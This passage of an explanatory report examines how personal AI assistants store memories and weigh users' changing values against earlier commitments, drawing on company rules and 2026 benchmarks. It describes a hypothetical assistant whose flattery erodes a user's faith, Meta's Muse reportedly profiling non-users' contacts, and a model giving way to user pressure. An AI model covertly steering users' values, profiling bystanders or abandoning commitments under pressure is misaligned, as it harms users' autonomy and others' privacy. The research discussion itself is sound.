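Meta promises more for Muse, its personal agent. *Introducing Muse* (2026) says it will turn long-term goals into plans and act on details a person mentioned only once. Muse keeps a document of the user's lasting preferences and commitments, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's Muse Is Better at Surveilling Than Helping Me* (2026), which summarizes a review in WIRED. The user can edit the document but can't switch this memory off completely. Holding would need a separate place for commitments such as this, but the user may not want to be held to everything she has agreed to do.

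Muse also gives users an audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do. This would help Alice see that it had booked her interview practice on Sundays. It would help less in showing how three years of praise had affected her, because that influence came from what the assistant said, not from the tasks it carried out.

An assistant's memory can also include the people around its user. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) found that Muse's internal instructions have it map users' contacts, including people who don't use Muse. Tech Times' *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that the instructions call for hourly updates to these profiles and cover ways to strengthen the user's relationships. That could be kind if it meant reminding Alice to call a friend from church she had lost touch with. But it also gives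 the assistant some influence over whom she stays close to, and her friends probably affect her values.

Accurate memory matters more when an assistant acts for its user, as OpenAI's Dots do. *OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) describes them as personal agents inside the ChatGPT app, and CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that they can schedule meetings and arrange travel. If an outdated note leads a chatbot to give Alice a poor answer, she can correct it, but an agent relying on the same note might turn down a Sunday shift she wanted before she knew about the offer.

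### What the companies' rules favor

An assistant's memory determines what it knows about its user's earlier wishes, and its maker's rules partly determine what it should do about them.

OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, when two instructions from the same person conflict, the later one generally takes precedence, which is the simplest form of Tracking. The Model Spec makes an exception for games, bets and similar arrangements in which the user has asked the assistant to ignore what they say later, but even then the assistant must let the user stop if they clearly want to.

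This exception is the closest the Model Spec comes to Holding, and Alice's diet rule might fit it. Her assistant could decline her first request for a burger because she told it to expect one. If she then said she was serious and wanted the rule gone, the assistant would have to give way at once. It probably couldn't require a day's notice. Giving way protects her from being trapped by her earlier decision, but it leaves her little help against a craving, since a person with a craving is usually serious about it.

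OpenAI wrote these rules for messages within a conversation, but a promise made years ago may reach the model only as a line in a profile. If the line reads "Alice prefers healthy food", it no longer contains an instruction that could conflict with her order, so the exception for prior arrangements does not apply.

The Model Spec also covers long-term interests. If a conversation seems to be heading away from the user's broader goals, the assistant should briefly say so and then respect the user's decision. This is still Tracking, with a reminder added, and it works well for Alice's wish to leave medicine, since the assistant can ask about unpaid leave and then write the letter. Other passages tell models not to flatter users or steer them in pursuit of an agenda, which supports the part of Resisting about not causing changes in users' values. But Alice's assistant had no agenda when it weakened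 her faith, so only the rule against flattery would have applied to any of what it did.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment. Under it, Claude should consider what people want right now, the deeper aims behind their requests and their long-term well-being, while respecting their right to make decisions about their own lives. The constitution warns against technology that serves people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, and says Claude should draw on what humanity has learned about being a good presence in someone's life. This is close to the standard of good assistance that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. To be a good presence in Alice's life, an assistant would at least have to mention her diet before ordering the burger.

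The constitution's test for dependence is whether a person would endorse relying on Claude in this way if they thought about it. This works well for someone who wants code written and has no wish to learn programming, but less well when the reliance has changed the person doing the endorsing, as it may have changed Alice. The constitution's rule about influence is more useful here. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about, something has probably gone wrong. This favors Resisting through openness, since Claude should avoid hidden influence, but the rule doesn't require it to reverse a change or refuse to count one.

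Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct puts human control above a model's capability, autonomy and success at its task, THE Journal reported in September 2026. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. For a personal assistant, this favors the user's current orders, because an assistant that kept paying the church after Alice told it to stop would be putting a task ahead of her control. The draft doesn't clearly rule out a waiting period she set up herself. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

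These rules agree on several points. They lean towards Tracking when a competent person insists, but also call for honesty, concern for long-term interests and limits on influence. This is a sensible default for strangers, whose commitments the assistant doesn't know. It is less adequate after ten years with the same person, when the assistant may have a record of a promise and may have influenced how the person changed.

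### Two ways to store the same promise

Suppose Alice's assistant keeps only a profile, which a background process has rewritten every week for ten years. When she is forty, the profile accurately describes her as an ambitious doctor who wants to run her department and used to be religious. When she asks the assistant to cancel the donations, it cancels them, and nobody has to decide whether her earlier instruction still counts, because the profile no longer contains it. The engineers who chose to overwrite old entries settled the question in favor of Tracking, perhaps without discussing it.

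It isn't even a very good form of Tracking. The assistant can't remind Alice of a pledge that her congregation relied on, because the record of it disappeared too. Nor can it tell her how her views changed or what part the assistant played in that. If the profile is wrong, the assistant has no older version to compare it with.

Now suppose that the assistant also keeps a short list of commitments, separate from the profile, which no background process may edit. It could look like this:

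| | Diet rule | Church donations |
|---|---|---|
| Her words | "Refuse if I ask for unhealthy food" | "Keep paying a tenth, even if I try to stop" |
| When she gave it | March, at breakfast | At thirty |
| Did she ask to be held to it? | Yes | Yes |
| When it ends | After three months | At the next yearly renewal |
| How she can cancel | With a day's notice | At any time, after a reminder of any pledge |
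| What has happened since | Two burgers, both regretted | Stopped going to church at thirty-nine |

The assistant would have suggested the end dates and the ways to cancel when she gave the instructions. With this record, it can decline the burger at midnight, say when and why she made the rule, and tell her how to end it. It could not do any of that with a line saying that she likes salad.

An assistant can store a commitment without enforcing it. A tracking assistant could use the same list just to ask Alice about the rule before placing the order. Keeping the record lets Alice and the people who write the assistant's rules decide whether it should enforce the commitment, a choice they would lose if the assistant overwrote it.

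The other positions require different records. To resist changes it has caused, an assistant needs to know which choices it prompted and what it said about them. To weigh all of Alice's selves, it needs a record of her values on several dates, preferably with some sign of how strongly she held them. An assistant held to a standard of good assistance needs to know less about her past values, but it must be able to give her an honest account of its own conduct. None of this is technically difficult. Anthropic already offers developers a tool that lets Claude create, update and delete memory files. The developer stores these files and could keep every old version with its date.

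There are good reasons not to keep everything. A complete record of ten years of Alice's doubts, illnesses and quarrels would be dangerous if it leaked, and she might not want to read it. It could also give her earlier views more authority than she meant them to have. A list of the few things she has asked to be held to would be much shorter, and she could read it all in a minute.

A harder problem is that Alice can delete the assistant's memories of her. If she can erase the diet rule at midnight, she can avoid the day's notice. If she can't, the company is refusing to delete personal information about her, which may be worse. One solution is that when she deletes the rule, the assistant immediately removes her words, her reasons and her history of lapses, and keeps only an instruction not to order takeaways until the next evening. It should tell her about this delay when she makes the rule,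 and again when she deletes it. The assistant can stop her donations without keeping anything, because she didn't set them up to protect herself from a moment of weakness.

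## Whether assistants can recognise a change and keep a commitment

An assistant with a perfect record of Alice's diet rule still has to work out whether her next request for a burger reflects a new value, a bad day or the assistant's own suggestions. All five positions depend on telling these apart. Even Tracking does, because an assistant that mistakes a mood for a new value isn't serving the user's current values. Several tests from 2026 measure parts of this skill, and most of the models tested do badly.

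### Changes that the user never states

*HorizonBench*, whose survey of 160 people was mentioned earlier, is mainly a test of language models. A program generates a simulated user and sets the user's preferences and when they change. A language model then writes six months of chat to match. The preferences are linked, so one event can change several. The user mentions the event to the assistant but doesn't state the new preferences.

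In one example, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia is getting over a breakup in September and likes her assistant to comfort her with stories. By November, after a fire at the restaurant and a heritage award, she prefers step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a boost of confidence. The model must choose the best of five replies. The right one offers a three-step plan. Another tells a story, which would have been right in September, and the other three use different styles. The researchers know which reply is right because the program set her preferences. They could not learn this from real chats.

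The test has 4,245 questions about 360 such users, and 59% of the questions concern a preference that has changed. The average history is about as long as a 400-page book. Guessing would get 20% of the answers right.

| Company | Models tested, with the share of questions each answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (52.8%), 3.7 Sonnet (47.8%), Opus 4 (45.1%), Sonnet 4.5 (34.0%), 3.5 Haiku (32.5%), Sonnet 4 (32.2%), 3.5 Sonnet (29.8%), Haiku 4.5 (23.0%) |
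| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (41.2%), 3 Pro (40.9%), 3 Flash (25.8%), 2.0 Flash (24.7%), 2.5 Pro (22.8%), 2.0 Flash-Lite (20.9%), 2.5 Flash-Lite (19.5%), 2.5 Flash (15.7%), 3.1 Flash-Lite (15.1%) |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (24.6%), GPT-4.1 (19.5%), o3 (16.5%), o1 (16.0%), o4-mini (15.3%), o3-mini (14.9%), GPT-5 (13.5%), GPT-5 mini (12.5%) |

Companies have since released newer models. The low scores also partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. They kept a question only if five models all got it wrong without seeing the history, so the right reply is usually one that a model is unlikely to pick if it has no information about the user. This is how ten models could score below chance.

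All 25 models did worse on questions about changed preferences than on questions about unchanged ones, though the average difference was small (25.1% correct against 27.9%). When they answered wrongly about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. Belief-update failure, answering from a preference the user has dropped, accounts for only a small part of the low scores, because models also failed on nearly three-quarters of the questions about preferences that had never changed. The excess of outdated answers came mostly from histories written by o3, where the rate was 38.2%. The rate was close to 25% in histories written by the other two models.

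### One added sentence

For 200 questions about changed preferences, *HorizonBench* also tested two newer models and varied what they read.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| All six months of chat | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations, plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

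Removing months of irrelevant chat did not help, so finding the right passage was not the models' main difficulty. Their scores rose by 22 and 11 points when the user stated the new preference in one sentence. Even then, GPT-6 Astra got about half the questions wrong, so it also had trouble applying a preference it had just read. The models scored lowest when they worked from their notes, although the researchers had told them to write down any preference that changed and why.

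The events do usually imply the change. When the researchers showed three people the old preference and what the user had said about the event, most of the three picked the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases. (They had an easier task than the models, because they knew which preference to think about.)

Real life events are less reliable guides to changes in preferences. In the human survey, only about one event in six was followed by large shifts in related preferences, and the simulation uses a similar rate. An assistant that inferred a new preference from every promotion or house move would therefore usually be wrong. If Alice's assistant hears that she has married outside her faith, it shouldn't conclude that she wants to stop setting Sundays aside for religion. It could ask her, but a model can't do that in a multiple-choice test of prewritten replies.

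Searching old chats for passages that resemble the question does not solve the problem either. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, less often than picking passages at random would have (22.1%). The question and the relevant conversation can share few words, as with a request for encouragement and an earlier chat about a restaurant fire.

### Four ways to separate noise from change

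One way to tell a real change from a passing one is to wait for more evidence of it. For *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built 200 simulated users from more than a million anonymised social media actions. They treat an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated one as a possible change. An explicit action, such as a like, counts for one point, and an implicit one, such as watching a video to the end, counts for half. A lasting preference needs at least 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit, while a short-term interest, such as planning a cruise, needs only three.

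This is sensible for hobbies, but it would miss Alice's loss of faith if she mentioned it only once, quietly, and meant it. It would also count a habit that a recommender had created as a change. The data cover only 30 days, and each simulated user combines the records of about ten real people with similar interests, so some apparent changes in a user may be differences between people.

One part of the test required models to stop relying on expired interests, and they scored between about 57% and 80%, depending on the model and its memory. GPT-5.5 relied on an outdated interest in 51.4% of cases when it used Mem0, a commercial memory system that stores short dated facts and retrieves those most similar to the question, and in 25.7% when it used a profile that it kept rewriting. A fact about planning a cruise is still similar to questions about holidays long after the cruise is over, so similarity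 alone doesn't show that the fact has expired.

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 56 simulated users who order deliveries, visit shops and book travel, and who gain, drop or modify preferences between tasks. It includes irrelevant and deliberately misleading chats and purchases, which the agent has to ignore. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed about 50% of the tasks on average and got the same task right four times in a row only 34% of the time. Giving models a memory instead of the full history lowered the scores of the strongest ones but raised those of many weaker ones. Even when given the users' true preferences, the best family of models averaged only about 53%. Recognising a change is therefore not enough, since an assistant may know that Alice no longer eats meat and still order her the most popular dish.

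Another approach is to store the change itself. *TRANSMEM* (2026) describes a memory system that looks for messages on a familiar topic that introduce unfamiliar details. Once several have accumulated, a language model compares them with older facts and, if it finds a change, records the old preference, the new one, the reason and the date. On an earlier version of Jiang and colleagues' test, the system, run with two Qwen models, scored about two to five percentage points higher than the next-best memory system.

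Those gains are modest. The format would still suit any of the five positions, because it keeps the old value alongside the new one. However, the recorded reason is a model's interpretation of the conversations, and it might leave out the assistant's part in the change.

Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, add "uncertain" as a category between an established preference and a revised one. In their example, someone who likes savoury food mentions exploring local bakeries, and later says she has come to enjoy something sweet. When she has only mentioned the bakeries, a good assistant would not yet assume anything about whether her tastes have changed.

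Dey and colleagues had people choose between replies in 500 conversations. When a preference was established, people chose the reply that simply acted on it 90% of the time. When it was uncertain, they chose that kind of reply only 8.5% of the time, and mostly preferred replies that asked a question, checked the old preference or offered several options. Even after the user had revised a preference, they chose replies that asked or checked about 45% of the time, and replies that simply adopted the new preference 26% of the time.

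The eight models tested, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote a suitable kind of reply 83% of the time when preferences were established, 37% when they were uncertain and 48% when they had changed. The models usually went wrong by acting on what they remembered. They did much better at picking a suitable reply from a list, and when told which approach to take, they followed it 95% of the time. They could therefore ask a good question, but seldom did so without being told. Better prompts did not reliably fix this, though training on people's choices helped.

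*HorizonBench* also describes three related tests. STALE checks whether a model detects that later events have made an old fact obsolete, and whether it accepts a question's assumption that the fact still holds. Memora adds, revises and deletes information over periods of up to three months and penalises answers that use obsolete memories. PERMA follows preferences as they first appear and become more detailed.

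### Real people changing their minds

In these simulations, researchers decided in advance which changes were real. *Moral Change or Noise?*, the study in which people chose between hypothetical kidney patients, had no such predetermined classification. It sorted its 404 participants by how often they reversed their choices and by how much their apparent reasoning shifted between sessions. Of these, 147 were fairly stable on both measures and 153 were unstable on both.

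Members of the unstable group kept changing how much weight they gave to facts such as a patient's drinking or number of children. A model trained on their answers from one session usually became less accurate as they answered more questions, which is what we would expect if their values were developing. But people could also produce this pattern by treating each case separately or answering somewhat at random. Carelessness doesn't explain all the reversals, because people reversed themselves more often when they took longer to answer.

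Participants saw the repeated pairs twice in every session. Someone who gives two different answers in one session probably hasn't changed values in between, so the rate of such reversals gives a rough estimate of noise. Reversals between sessions would suggest a change in values only if they happened more often than that. An assistant could apply the same idea to Alice. If her enthusiasm for medicine varies a lot within an ordinary week, one gloomy message next month is weak evidence that her values have changed.

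This would help the assistant decide whether Alice has changed, but not why. *Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that choices alone are not enough, and that systems should also ask people for their reasons. It also suggests showing people their inconsistent answers. Alice could then say whether she had reconsidered or just wasn't paying attention.

### Ten rounds of argument

An assistant can keep a commitment only if the commitment stays in its memory. In Jiang and colleagues' test, each update dropped or rephrased about 14% of the lines in a profile. At the standard profile size, about 83% of the facts survived in some form, but often not in their original wording. Paraphrasing does little harm to a fact about someone's tastes, but it can remove the instruction that makes a rule binding.

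The assistant then has to keep to the commitment while the user argues. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, wrote 250 scenarios in which a long-term goal conflicts with an immediate wish, such as wanting to avoid injury but also wanting extreme workouts. One copy of the model Qwen3 235B defended the goal while another played a user who pushed back for ten rounds.

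Each extra round multiplied the odds that the defender would side with the immediate wish by about 1.4, according to the study's estimate. At that rate, a 5% chance of giving way in the first round would grow to about 55% by the tenth. Telling the defender about the user's background made no significant difference, but the defender gave way significantly more often when the user argued from personal experience. Alice would probably argue from experience at midnight, since she would be more likely to describe the patient she had just lost than to cite research on burgers.

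This result comes from one older model and simulated users, and Kelley and Riedl told the defender it could reconsider in response to good arguments. The users in the scenarios had a goal but hadn't asked anyone to hold them to it. Somebody who insists ten times may have changed their mind, in which case a tracking assistant should give way. The result is more troubling for Holding. If Alice has asked for a day's notice before her diet rule ends, the assistant shouldn't shorten that notice just because she argues well.

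When Alice agrees to the rule, the company could have ordinary software block takeaway orders until the notice period has passed, so that the rule doesn't depend on the model refusing her. The assistant could then sympathise with her, explain how to cancel the rule and even admit that she has a point, but it couldn't place the order. This would work only for rules that need no interpretation.

### What these tests count as correct

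Most of the tests have an answer key that takes a side in the dispute about whose values count.

| Test | What separates a change from noise | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| *HorizonBench* | The program records a life event that changed the preference | The reply that fits the newest preference |
| Jiang and colleagues | Repeated evidence, with short-term interests expiring | Using current preferences and dropping expired ones |
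| Chen and colleagues | The researchers decide which interactions are misleading | Completing the task in line with current preferences |
| Dey and colleagues | Labels for established, uncertain and revised preferences | Acting, asking or adapting, depending on the label |
| Kelley and Riedl | Nothing, since every scenario opposes a wish to a goal | Siding with the long-term goal |

The first three tests treat Tracking as correct, so an assistant that reminded Alice of her promise might lose marks for relying on an outdated preference. Dey and colleagues' test is more neutral because it also accepts questions. Kelley and Riedl's favours the earlier goal, and so in effect treats something like Holding as correct. These choices are reasonable for tests of memory or sycophancy, but a company that trained its assistant to score well on the first three would be training it to track.

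None of these tests requires a model to work out who caused the change. In *HorizonBench*, the cause is always a life event and never the assistant. Jiang and colleagues come closest. When they build their simulated users, they check whether mood, a passing trend or exposure to an algorithm might explain an apparent interest better than a deeper motive would. But they don't test whether a model can make the same check.

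### A test that includes the assistant's influence

A better test could extend a simulator like this one so that the assistant's messages can also change what the user wants. Researchers would take the size of these effects from experiments with people, such as the month-long trial of ChatGPT. They would run each simulated user twice with the same life events, once with the assistant under test and once with a plain one that only answers factual questions. The difference between the two runs would estimate how much the tested assistant changed what the user wants. The plain assistant is a debatable baseline, but researchers could state that choice and rerun the simulation with other baselines, which they could not do with Alice's life.

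Every history would end with the same request, so that the model could not find the answer in the wording. Suppose the user asks for a burger:

| What happened before | Tracking | Holding | Resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad day, and no diet rule | Order it | Order it | Order it |
| A bad day, and a rule with a day's notice | Ask whether she wants to drop the rule | Decline, and explain how to cancel | Leave it to the other two, since the assistant didn't cause the wish |
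| She dropped the rule last month after thinking it over | Order it | Order it | Order it |
| No rule, but the assistant had suggested most of her recent burgers | Order it | Order it | Order it, mention the suggestions and stop making them |

An assistant that obeys every request would do well in the first and third cases, where one that refuses every burger would fail. The researchers would publish a separate score for each position instead of choosing one as correct. They would also ask the model what had changed and why, and compare its explanation with the simulator's record. A model could lose marks for misunderstanding the user even if it happened to place the right order.

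In the second case, the user would keep arguing for ten rounds. In some runs she would only be tempted to break her diet, and in others she would give a new reason to stop, such as a doctor's advice that it was harming her. An assistant that never yields would fail the runs with a new reason. The test would also need many histories in which the assistant had no influence, because otherwise a model could score well by attributing every change to its own influence.
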